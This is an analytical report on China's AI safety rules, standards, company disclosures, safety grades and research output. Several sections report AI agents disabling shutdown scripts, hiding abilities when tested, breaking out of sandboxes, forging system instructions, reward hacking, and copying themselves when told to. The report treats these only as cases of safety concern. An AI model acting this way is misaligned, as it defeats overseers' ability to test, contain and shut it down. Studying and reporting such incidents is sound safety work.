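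Once a company offers a public service, regulators can inspect the training data, annotation and algorithms behind it, according to Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology interviewed by The Indian Express. But no rule gives outside evaluators the continuing access during development that Amodei has proposed for American laboratories. There is also no compute threshold above which a company must tell the government about a training run.

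For the risk of losing control of AI, the most serious gap in the rules is internal use. A company could have thousands of agents write its code and design its next model without filing anything under the 2023 measures. The incidents that have worried researchers most, including the break-in at Hugging Face, involved agents that a developer was testing internally.

The measures regulate services, and Zhao says that publishing open weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. Another company that uses those weights to build a chatbot for the Chinese public would have to comply, but a user who runs the model privately would not. The measures also don't cover a service that a Chinese company offers only to foreigners. They protect the Chinese public from what models produce, but do much less to protect foreigners from attacks carried out with Chinese models.

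### TC260's framework, from 2024 to 2026

TC260's guidance covers much of what the binding rules leave out. According to AI Safety in China, the first version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024, was the first document from a Chinese standards body to give substantial attention to frontier risks. That version says a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power can't be ruled out.

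*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes what changed in version 2.0 a year later. The drafters of version 2.0 warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones and that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They advised developers to keep sensitive data on those weapons out of training and to have a way to cut off a system in extreme situations. They also proposed grading risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale.

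TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, describes some of these dangers as having already occurred. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they noticed an evaluation, and broke out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development might outrun human control.

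The same document names innovation as the first priority. It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, notes that the list includes threats to national ideology and "cognitive warfare". So version 3.0 is good evidence that Chinese officials and experts recognise loss of control as a risk, but we can infer little from it about how they rank that risk.

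The framework recommends that developers validate safety during training, but none of its recommendations are binding. The tests may not be ready either. Wang Zhiwei is a division head at a Cyberspace Administration technical centre that helped write the framework. He said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

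### Agents and emergencies

Guidance is becoming law fastest for AI agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly in China in early 2026 and prompted warnings from the industry ministry, the national computer emergency team and the state security ministry. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing and using OpenClaw safely, and published a 90-page report on agents that listed 11 threats and proposed eight new standards.

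TC260 released a guide to deploying agents in July and opened consultations on how agents interact and how developers should build them. Members have also proposed a standard on how agents process data. SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) says some high-impact operations, such as those in critical infrastructure, would need two human checks. A TC260 guide from September 2025 explains how to classify and respond to AI security incidents but doesn't explicitly address frontier risks.

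In July the national standards authority approved work on a mandatory standard for agent safety. The main drafters are China Mobile, a state standards institute and the national computer emergency team. Xinhua reports that the drafters are concerned about leaks, uncontrolled permissions, tool misuse, and agents that depart from their instructions. It also reports that the standard will give regulators a legal basis for market access and testing. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) describes the work on agents as extending Chinese rules beyond content and training data. But the mandatory standard will cover only products for the public, so it would not apply to agents that a developer uses internally.

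### The AI law that scholars keep drafting

China has no comprehensive AI law. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, the State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2023 that it would work towards one, and a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that August. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law published their own in 2024, and a group at Nanjing University published one in April 2026.

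Some of these proposals would close the gaps. The Academy's outline for a fourth version would require developers of foundation models to monitor and prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control. A draft that CSET translated would require developers to assess safety risks and set up human supervision. An updated expert draft also added protection for whistleblowers, according to AI Safety in China. The 13-page Nanjing text is less than half as long as the other two and leaves most details to later regulations.

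It is uncertain whether any of this will pass. The government's later legislative plans changed their wording on an AI law. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the expert drafts, sees the change as a turn towards updating many existing laws, according to AI Safety in China. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that a single AI law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. In August, however, a foreign ministry official said China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

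### Does guidance become law?

Sheehan and Singer think the frameworks could preview binding rules, and that China is likely to turn such guidance into rules much faster than the United States. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks critics overlook how much AI regulation Beijing is planning. The frameworks could instead be a substitute for binding rules, since a company can endorse one without giving anything up, and officials can point to it when foreigners ask what China is doing about severe risks. Zhang, a law professor then in Hong Kong, argues that Chinese AI regulation is deliberately lenient, protects the public little and mainly signals support for the industry (2024).

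Past cases give each side some support. Four months after the 2024 framework, TC260 published a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and by September 2025 a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content was in force. The labelling standard is the best example for the first reading, but a weak one, because regulations from 2022 and 2023 already required labels and the standard only settled how to apply them.

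Privacy legislation took longer. TC260's recommended standard on personal information dates from 2017, and a law covering much of the same ground followed in 2021, though the standard itself is still voluntary. The 2024 test document for chatbots is also voluntary, but companies have to take it seriously because regulators use it when they review filings. In a smaller case, TC260 published a draft guide on home camera security in March 2026, and a proposal for a national standard followed within weeks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026).

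Guidance on severe risks has a worse record of becoming binding. The framework has included loss of control since 2024, and two revisions have made the warning more detailed, but neither has led to a specific duty. The advice to keep weapons data out of training is more than a year old and still voluntary.

In the successful cases, the product was already in public use, a regulator already had power over it, and a laboratory could test for compliance. Agents sold to the public meet the first two conditions and partly meet the third, so a binding rule on them is likely. Self-improvement and deception of evaluators would mostly occur inside a company, where no regulator has a clear mandate, and tests for these behaviours are immature. Guidance on those risks looks more like a record of official concern than an early draft of a rule. A guest on ChinaTalk's podcast similarly said in *Xi-Trump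 to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing had raised safety for discussion but had not settled its view.

The final version of the mandatory agent standard will provide the best evidence for judging these readings. If it requires tests of whether an agent accepts shutdown and reports its actions honestly, a concern from the frameworks will have become law. If it covers only permissions, leaks and plug-ins, the second reading will look stronger.

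### Enforcement

Regulators have shown they can stop a launch. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules, and released several major products once the rules took effect. By the end of 2024 the agency had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services. It doesn't publish how many it rejected or sent back, so outsiders can't tell how hard the tests are to pass.

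After products launch, regulators have mostly enforced the rules through campaigns. The Cyberspace Administration said in June 2025 that the first phase of a campaign against the abuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. Targets included face-swapping tools and services that had not filed. These figures come from the agency and measure its activity more than the campaign's effect.

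There seems to be no public case in which a Chinese regulator punished a developer for failing to guard against a severe risk. Because no rule specifically required developers to do so, the lack of punishment is little evidence of whether officials care. It also means nobody has seen how strictly officials would enforce such a rule against a leading company.

### Compared with Europe and the United States

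China has stricter requirements before a chatbot's launch than the European Union or the United States, but the EU requires more on severe risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, test the models and report serious incidents, and the EU has been able to fine them since August 2026. The United States has no comparable federal law, but a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. China does not require an equivalent report. American companies therefore have some duties on severe risks that their Chinese rivals lack, although the Chinese companies must comply with censorship and filing requirements. A Chinese developer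 that offers a large enough model in the EU must also meet the EU's requirements, so its clearest legal duty to test for severe risks may come from EU law.

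## Audits of what Chinese companies disclose and do about safety

No Chinese rule requires developers to publish their safety tests, so outsiders see only what each company chooses to release. According to one count, 1 percent of Chinese models come with published safety results at launch. Half of the leading developers publish such results, according to another count. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of models and the second is a share of leading developers.

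### Counting releases, companies and grades

In the largest count, SemiAnalysis listed 741 product models and 116 research models from the nine main developers, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for safety results, according to Arab 48. It counted a result only if it was for a named model and gave a number or a substantive finding on a topic such as harmful output, jailbreaks, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general claims about safety training, and it did not apply a flagship model's results to its smaller versions.

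By that rule, 31 of the 857 releases (3.6 percent) had a result, and nine (1.1 percent) had one by launch. At least 16 others got one after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a delay of 349 days in one case, according to SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026). Only four of the nine launch documents covered how the model behaved, and three covered cyberattacks or biology. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, though GLM-5.3 came closest.

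Concordia AI counted companies instead, and found that five of ten leading developers had published safety results with at least one release in the past year, compared with three of thirteen in its 2025 report. That is a rise from 23 to 50 percent, but counting fewer companies may exaggerate it. If all ten were among the original thirteen and the other three published nothing, the share rose only to 38 percent.

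The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts set the grades in July from public documents and a company survey, using evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | December 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
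| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | D- | No |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, the area closest to what SemiAnalysis counted. None had published a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a limit. The reviewers called it "complete passivity" to leave existential safety entirely to government guidance. But they found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers and credited it with some preparation for incidents and for the risks of internal use.

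Some of the indicators give companies credit for things other than safety work, such as answering the institute's own survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The index leaves out six of the nine main Chinese developers. In the previous edition, the reviewers said China's rules on labelling and incident reporting gave its companies stronger accountability than Western companies on some indicators, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

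### How 1 percent and 50 percent can both be right

If ten developers each release 20 models in a year, and five of them publish a safety result for one model each, then half of the developers have published a result, but only 2.5 percent of the releases have one. The real release rate is close to this, since 857 releases in less than six years come to about 95 per company.

Many releases are variants of the same model. A company that publishes a model in six sizes, each with an ordinary and a reasoning version, has made 12 releases. If it tests only the flagship, it scores one in 12, however thorough the test was. That score is harsh when the smallest versions could do little harm, but variants can behave differently, and people download the small ones most. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking companies by these percentages because companies name and divide their models differently.

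The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests. But old releases can't explain most of the gap, because SemiAnalysis found no published result for 93 percent of reasoning models, and Chinese companies have released nearly all of those since late 2024.

The most useful figure for decisions about severe risk would be the share of each developer's strongest models that had dangerous-capability test results before anyone could download them. Neither count measures this, but the SemiAnalysis findings suggest that the share with results from a full set of tests is close to zero.

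### What a fair comparison with American companies would need

SemiAnalysis gave no American figures. The leading American companies publish safety reports with some major launches, but their reporting rate would also be well below 100 percent if someone counted every small model and date-stamped update. Google and Meta have released many small open-weight models. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* reports that only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks in Stanford's AI Index.

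A fair comparison would take the most capable model each company released in, say, every half-year and apply the same counting rule to both countries. It would record whether the results came out before the model did, and count refusal tests separately from dangerous-capability tests, since a single toxicity score shouldn't count as much as a biology evaluation. It should also separate open models from closed ones, because late results matter more when the weights are public and the developer can't fix a problem after launch as it could with a closed model.

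Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would almost certainly still come out ahead of every Chinese developer. xAI might not, given its grades.

### Tests that companies do not publish

A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests. Any company with a public chatbot in China has had to test it for forbidden content, and the results go to the regulator. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes safety assessment reports of more than 100 pages and, citing the Wall Street Journal, banks of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. ChinAI reported that CAICT also scheduled a round of voluntary tests for June and July 2026 and planned to issue certificates and publicise results afterwards. A certificate that gave no specific finding would not count under SemiAnalysis' rule.

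It is much less clear whether companies privately test for biological risks or loss of control. DeepSeek's public description of its training mentions safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal risk management. But Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticizes the company for releasing V3.2 in December 2025 with documentation that didn't mention any safety tests. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats an anonymous claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before a release but doesn't mention it. The post puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five.

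That number is a guess, but silence is weak evidence that a company didn't test, because it would usually want to publish reassuring results. Z.ai reported no cyber benchmark results for GLM-5.2, as CAISI noted, but published two for GLM-5.3 about two months later. It may well have run similar tests on the earlier model. Companies also don't always hide bad results. According to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek reported in its own technical papers that its model's jailbreak rate was up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

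Outsiders can fill part of the gap, though they can usually test only what a company has already released. In October, the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested a DeepSeek model without the company's help, The Straits Times reports in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

Secrecy does harm even if a Chinese company tests carefully, because policymakers in Washington won't give it credit for tests it doesn't publish. Transformer points out that doubts about DeepSeek strengthen the case for export controls and for American companies to race and cut corners.

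### The 2024 pledge and what companies have done since

Nobody seems to have published a check on whether the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge have kept it. CAICT is central to corporate safety commitments, according to Concordia AI, but it is the industry ministry's think tank and so hardly a neutral judge. SemiAnalysis and the Future of Life Institute did not measure companies against the pledge. Voluntary promises have a poor record in the United States, where the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels.

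Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. The clearest Chinese example is Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. The article contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for lasting access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. Z.ai's approach gave its partners only two weeks before attackers could get the same model, which is very little time to repair flaws in widely used software.

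Z.ai handled a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, differently. It first appeared on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha, and developers were using it before Z.ai confirmed it had made the model. Until then, they could not have looked up Z.ai's safety results for the model, even if any existed.

Moonshot says it reduced the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and outsiders can check by how much because the weights are public. For example, they could repeat the browser-flaw test on which K3 scored 32 percent. A clearly lower score would support Moonshot's account, while a higher one would suggest that the model's extra coding training had outweighed the restrictions.

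In October ByteDance's research unit, Seed, told staff that it was setting up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The department will write rules for model behaviour, train models to follow them, build safety tests, and monitor risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Its head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. Chinese AI teams had mostly left this work to company-wide compliance departments, and Seed is reportedly the first frontier developer in China to separate it from compliance (Lianhe Zaobao, *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*).

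The reporting line matters because a compliance department mainly checks whether a product meets the rules, and Chinese rules don't cover most severe risks. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed also promised the department computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams and began recruiting ten researchers. Computing power is scarce in China, so keeping that promise would be a credible sign that Seed takes safety seriously. So far, the only evidence is an announcement. It is not known whether Yan can delay a launch, and the next flagship model's release will show whether the department publishes its test results.

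DeepSeek has published work on reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task. This can happen because training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, and the score only approximates what the developer wants. In a 2016 example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, and the agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets without finishing the race. A coding agent can similarly learn to find the answers instead of solving the problem. In October, Concordia AI discussed DeepSeek's methods for limiting reward hacking in agents.

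DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is weak evidence that the company cares about severe risks. Customers don't want an agent that fakes its results, so a company would want to fix reward hacking anyway. The work is still useful for safety, because OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause of its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

### What technical papers admit

Colville reviewed what Chinese developers' publications in 2026 reveal about agents misbehaving during training and testing.

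| Developer | What it reported |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | An agent denied access to GitHub, a site for sharing code, reached it another way. It also tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. |
| Moonshot | Early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the training systems. |
| Z.ai and Xiaomi | Agents used network access that their sandboxes allowed to look for answers outside the test. |
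| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 tried to leave its sandbox for answers. GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to do so of the models tested. |
| MiniMax | Models gamed their rewards in mathematical proofs and chatbot training. |

None of the developers reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident at another company, and Colville knows of no outside evaluator who has found such a case. Frontier Security said Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox, but Colville describes that sandbox as misconfigured because it let the model reach a list of websites that included GitHub. That makes the case much less alarming than an escape from a secure system.

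The table probably reflects the developers' candour more than their models' behaviour. MiniMax did not say whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes, and Moonshot did not mention its model's habit of looking for answers outside. Alibaba did not measure whether the attempts in its comparison succeeded, and it reported the worst result for a competitor's model. DeepSeek has the lowest grade of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, but it was the most open about incidents, so an auditor who only counted reported incidents would mark it down for its openness.

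Z.ai also disclosed a list of software flaws, all of which it said were already public. It has since taken the list down, leaving outsiders with one less way to see what GLM-5.3 can find. Chinese rules control how companies disclose such flaws, and Colville takes the change as a sign that disclosure depends on the government's approval. Z.ai now publishes through state databases, which fits that reading, but there is no public record of an official order to remove the list.

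### Whether the world would hear of a break-in

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal tool for downloading software packages, and Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, disclosed it before OpenAI did. If a Chinese company's agents carried out a similar attack, public disclosure would therefore depend a good deal on the victim.

A foreign victim could do the same if it could identify whose agents were responsible, while a Chinese victim might tell only the authorities. If the damage stayed inside the developer's own systems, outsiders would probably learn of it only from a later technical paper or a leak. Leaks are less likely when leakers have no protection, and the Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

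A major attack on a foreign company would therefore probably become known, but most near misses would not. This hurts safety research, because near misses are more common than disasters and developers elsewhere could learn from them.

### Why companies publish so little

Lack of money is probably a minor reason. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai don't make a profit, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. That could limit expensive biology studies, but publishing the results of tests already run costs very little. Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai but got almost the same score from the Future of Life Institute.

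Competition explains more, because the smaller companies must keep releasing models to raise the funds they need, as Hindustan Times notes, and rivals soon overtake each new model. A company in that position will not want to delay a launch for a safety report, which fits the finding that more results came out after launch than at or before it. However, American companies also compete with each other, and the three leading ones publish much more.

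The difference in legal pressure is the best-supported explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI is the strongest evidence because the index's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, yet its framework earned a better grade than Z.ai's or Alibaba's safety policies. Legal pressure evidently led xAI to publish a framework even though the company apparently had little interest in safety. It had less effect on the quality of the companies' documents, which reviewers criticised for vague thresholds and a lack of independent audits. Chinese companies also produce long reports where their own regulator requires them.

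State control of information matters most for disclosures of incidents and software flaws. Beijing has less obvious reason to object to published refusal rates, and DeepSeek's admissions suggest that companies have some freedom to disclose even incidents. The draft export rules could make companies more cautious, because a developer that published high scores for escaping sandboxes or self-replication might give officials grounds to block its model.

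It is hardest to judge whether Chinese developers are simply less concerned about safety. Graylin and colleagues found that companies mostly treated it as a matter of compliance. But according to the newsletter Inferential Gap, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, has called safety the "fundamental precondition for the technology's continued existence" when systems become powerful enough to change civilisation. Colville reports that Tang has also made superintelligence and self-improving AI explicit goals. Leaders of American companies combine the same concern and ambition, and their statements have been a poor guide to what their companies do.

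The duties the EU imposes on severe risks may help to distinguish between two of these explanations, weak legal pressure at home and lack of concern. If Chinese companies that offer their most capable models in the EU start giving European officials results from thorough tests of biological and loss-of-control risks, weak legal pressure at home was probably the main obstacle. If they withdraw the models or do the minimum, lack of concern becomes more plausible, though they might also want to avoid the cost of compliance. The public may not find out how thorough the tests were, because companies can give officials the results without publishing them.

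## Counts of safety research, its funding and surveys of opinion

By mid-2026, Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 papers a month on the safety of frontier models, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode citing Concordia AI's database. Most of these papers come from universities, and Chinese companies publish far less about AI safety, so the count is better evidence of what academics study than of how carefully developers behave.

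### What counts as a Chinese safety paper

*The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) counts papers and preprints that study the safety of frontier models, which in practice means large general-purpose models or models built for scientific research. It includes work on watermarking and deepfake detection, which have little to do with loss of control, but excludes work on smaller models and on protecting model weights from theft.

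A paper counts as Chinese if Chinese authors made a "substantial contribution", which takes some judgement to decide. One of the groups on Concordia AI's list belongs to Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company, and some of ByteDance's safety papers came from staff in the United States.

The rules changed most clearly for research groups. Concordia AI listed 13 key groups in October 2023. For its 2024 report, it required each group to have at least three qualifying papers with one of the group's researchers among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work. It dropped five groups, merged two and added four, which shortened the list to 11 while the field was growing.

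A less obvious problem with the paper count is that the meaning of "frontier" changes. The 2024 report classed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models, but not GPT-3. Two years later, anyone could download a model much better than GPT-3.5, so a group that had always studied attacks on small models could enter the database just by switching to a larger one. Some of the growth in papers probably reflects easier access to good models rather than greater concern about safety.

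| Source of the figure | Period | Papers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI's 2024 report | April to October 2023 | 6 |
| Concordia AI's 2024 report | November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| 2025 report, according to ZDNet Korea | Average for the earlier year | 11 |
| 2025 report, according to ZDNet Korea | Average for the later year | 26 |
| 2026 report, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* | June 2025 to April 2026 | Up about 60 percent |
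| Database, according to Cognitive Revolution | Mid-2026 | 50–60 |

The apparent fall from 15 papers a month to 11 between the first two reports is probably an effect of averaging. Seven months at 6 papers a month and six months at 15 average about 10 a month, close to the 2025 report's starting figure of 11.

The later figures don't quite match either. A 60 percent rise from 26 gives 42, well short of 50 to 60. But 26 is the average for a year in which output was rising, so the June 2025 level was probably higher, and a level of 31 to 38 would make the figures consistent. Either way, growth has slowed. The yearly average more than doubled in the 2025 report, whereas a 60 percent rise in ten months is equivalent to about 75 percent a year.

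### Against all AI research, and against the West

Safety is a very small part of Chinese AI research. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted about 242,000 AI publications worldwide in 2023 and attributed 23 percent of them to China, or about 4,600 a month. Concordia AI counted 6 to 15 Chinese safety papers a month in that period, or 0.1 to 0.3 percent of China's total. Even 55 safety papers a month would be only about 1.2 percent of China's 2023 total, which has since grown. The two counts also cover different kinds of work, because many of Concordia AI's papers are preprints and most of Stanford's publications apply AI to some other field.

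A shortage of good researchers doesn't explain the small share. Forty-one of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 were Chinese, up from 33 in 2021, according to Blockport. Eight of Concordia AI's 11 groups had a senior researcher with a major research honour, though the honour was often for work unrelated to safety.

No good figure exists for Western output counted under the same rules. Nathan Labenz, who hosts Cognitive Revolution, asked AI chatbots and got estimates of 50 to a few hundred papers a month for the English-speaking countries, but these are little better than guesses. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used a much broader definition and found about 30,000 safety papers worldwide from 2017 to 2022, or more than 400 a month. Because the definitions differ so much, a ratio of Chinese to Western papers means little unless one team counts both.

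### What the papers are about

In 2024 the largest category was alignment, which tries to make a model's aims and behaviour match what people want. Interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, was a small category. By the time of the 2025 report, Chinese groups were also actively working on interpretability, detecting deception and aligning systems more capable than people, according to ZDNet Korea.

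*Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (December 2024), from a group at Fudan University, is one of the best-known Chinese safety papers. The researchers gave models agent tools, told them to copy themselves, and counted a trial as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90 percent. These results contradicted OpenAI and Google, which had already examined the question and reported that their own, stronger models posed little risk of this kind. Because the models were following an instruction, the trials measure their ability to copy themselves, not whether they would do so unprompted.

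*Evaluation Faking* (May 2025), by some of the same researchers, followed up a chance observation that a reasoning model sometimes recognised ordinary safety tests and then behaved more safely. In systematic comparisons, reasoning models recognised a test 16 percent more often than other models did, and larger models changed their behaviour more than small ones. Giving a model a simple memory made it 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test and raised its safety score by 19 percent. If these results hold generally, published scores overstate how safe models are, especially the most capable ones. American and British testers have reported the same problem with American models.

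Chinese interpretability papers from 2026 use ideas familiar to AI safety researchers in Berkeley. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* starts from the concern that training makes a model comply on the surface while its internal representations stay unaligned. An earlier Peking University study found that a simple linear formula, applied to a model's internal activity, could recover the model's representation of a person's beliefs. A similar method might one day reveal when a model's answer differs from what it internally represents as true, but the study did not test that.

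Government-backed groups mostly build safety tests. Concordia AI had recorded more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024, including some from at least three state-backed institutes. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 leading models and found widespread weaknesses, particularly in autonomous agents, scientific uses, robots and catastrophic risks. Yi Zeng, a Beijing scientist who has warned about severe AI risks for years, co-wrote the paper. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose model tests cover similar dangers, accounts for roughly one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk.

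### Originality and use

Chinese safety research mostly follows a Western agenda, and the researchers say so. In July 2026 Labenz attended the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where speakers showed the logos of METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the British institute on their slides to credit them for earlier work or inspiration. They named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as the places they wanted to match. A paper from the Shanghai laboratory, with the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, as last author, cites a British-led proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" in its first paragraph.

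Researchers can follow an agenda without copying results, as the self-replication paper shows. Chinese groups also put more effort into a few subjects of their own, including robots. One group showed how to make the models that control robots fail, and six months later published a training method that made such models harder to attack. The Shanghai laboratory's FLAMES test scores models on harmony, a traditional Chinese value, as well as the usual measures of harmlessness. AI Safety in China has covered work on safer protein models, which matters for biological risk.

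At an event around the Shanghai conference, Labenz saw a talk on concentrating hazardous knowledge in a few "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model, so that the developer could remove them. This may be the most useful idea for open-weight models, though nobody seems to have published it in China yet. A company could train one model on everything, publish the weights without the dangerous parts, and give the full version only to vetted biologists. The American company AE Studio and Anthropic published a similar method the same month. Labenz thinks the Chinese group arrived at it independently. That is possible, but a slide isn't enough to judge whether they did or whether the method works.

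It is much less clear whether Chinese companies use any of this research, though some contribute to it. Concordia AI's 2024 list included a ByteDance team with papers on "unlearning", which removes particular knowledge from a trained model. Colville reports that a June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, on how to reward coding agents, concluded that reward hacking was "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" at Z.ai. If the phrase is literal, the sum exceeds a year of all Western charitable funding for AI safety, so the claim needs better evidence than a headline.

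These examples show that companies do research, but not whether they use the methods in the models that people download. Many developers withhold details of their internal safety tests, according to Colville, so outsiders can rarely tell. The best evidence of use would be a model report that identifies a safety method and its source, and includes test results with and without the method.

### Why independent groups have so little money

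Most early Western work on severe AI risks came from non-profits funded by a few rich donors. China also has many rich people, with 539 billionaires worth $2.2 trillion in total, compared with 989 worth $8.4 trillion in the United States, according to Forbes figures cited by ChinaTalk. American billionaires are about four times as wealthy in total, but American charities received about 27 times as much as Chinese charities in 2023 ($557 billion against $21 billion).

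Two laws from 2016 help to explain the difference. The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and work "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". It encourages private donors to support services the state already approves of, and they have done so. In 2023, 37 percent of donations went to health and 25 percent to education. Companies, which have more to lose than individuals if they displease officials, supplied 77 percent of the money, whereas in the United States individuals gave 67 percent.

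China's Overseas NGO Law requires a foreign non-profit to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under police supervision, so an American donor could not simply send a grant for safety research in Beijing. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits got 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad before the law and the same share from domestic sources a few years later. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent groups in China have "basically no money".

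*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an early forum post, describes the only group its author knew of doing technical alignment work in China. The group's founder paid for everything personally and couldn't navigate the Western grant system. This is one person's account, and the field has grown a great deal since.

### What the state pays for, and what researchers leave alone

The state pays for most of the larger institutions, but safety is a side activity at nearly all of them, including CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which trains its own models. The Shanghai and Beijing city governments each set up an AI safety and governance laboratory in 2024, though by the end of that year Concordia AI had seen no news of the Shanghai laboratory's work. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*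 that the China AI Safety and Development Association's main job was to represent China abroad and that it wasn't set up to test models.

Companies also pay for some safety work. More than 6,000 companies are on the government's list of approved AI products, according to ChinaTalk, and a small industry helps others get on it. The companies that pay for this help want to pass the official tests, which barely cover severe risks.

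A graduate who worries about loss of control therefore has few options: some poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of posts at state bodies. ChinaTalk's writer, who lived in Beijing, met talented people who wanted to do this work full-time but had to treat it as a hobby, although it can be a well-paid career in San Francisco or London.

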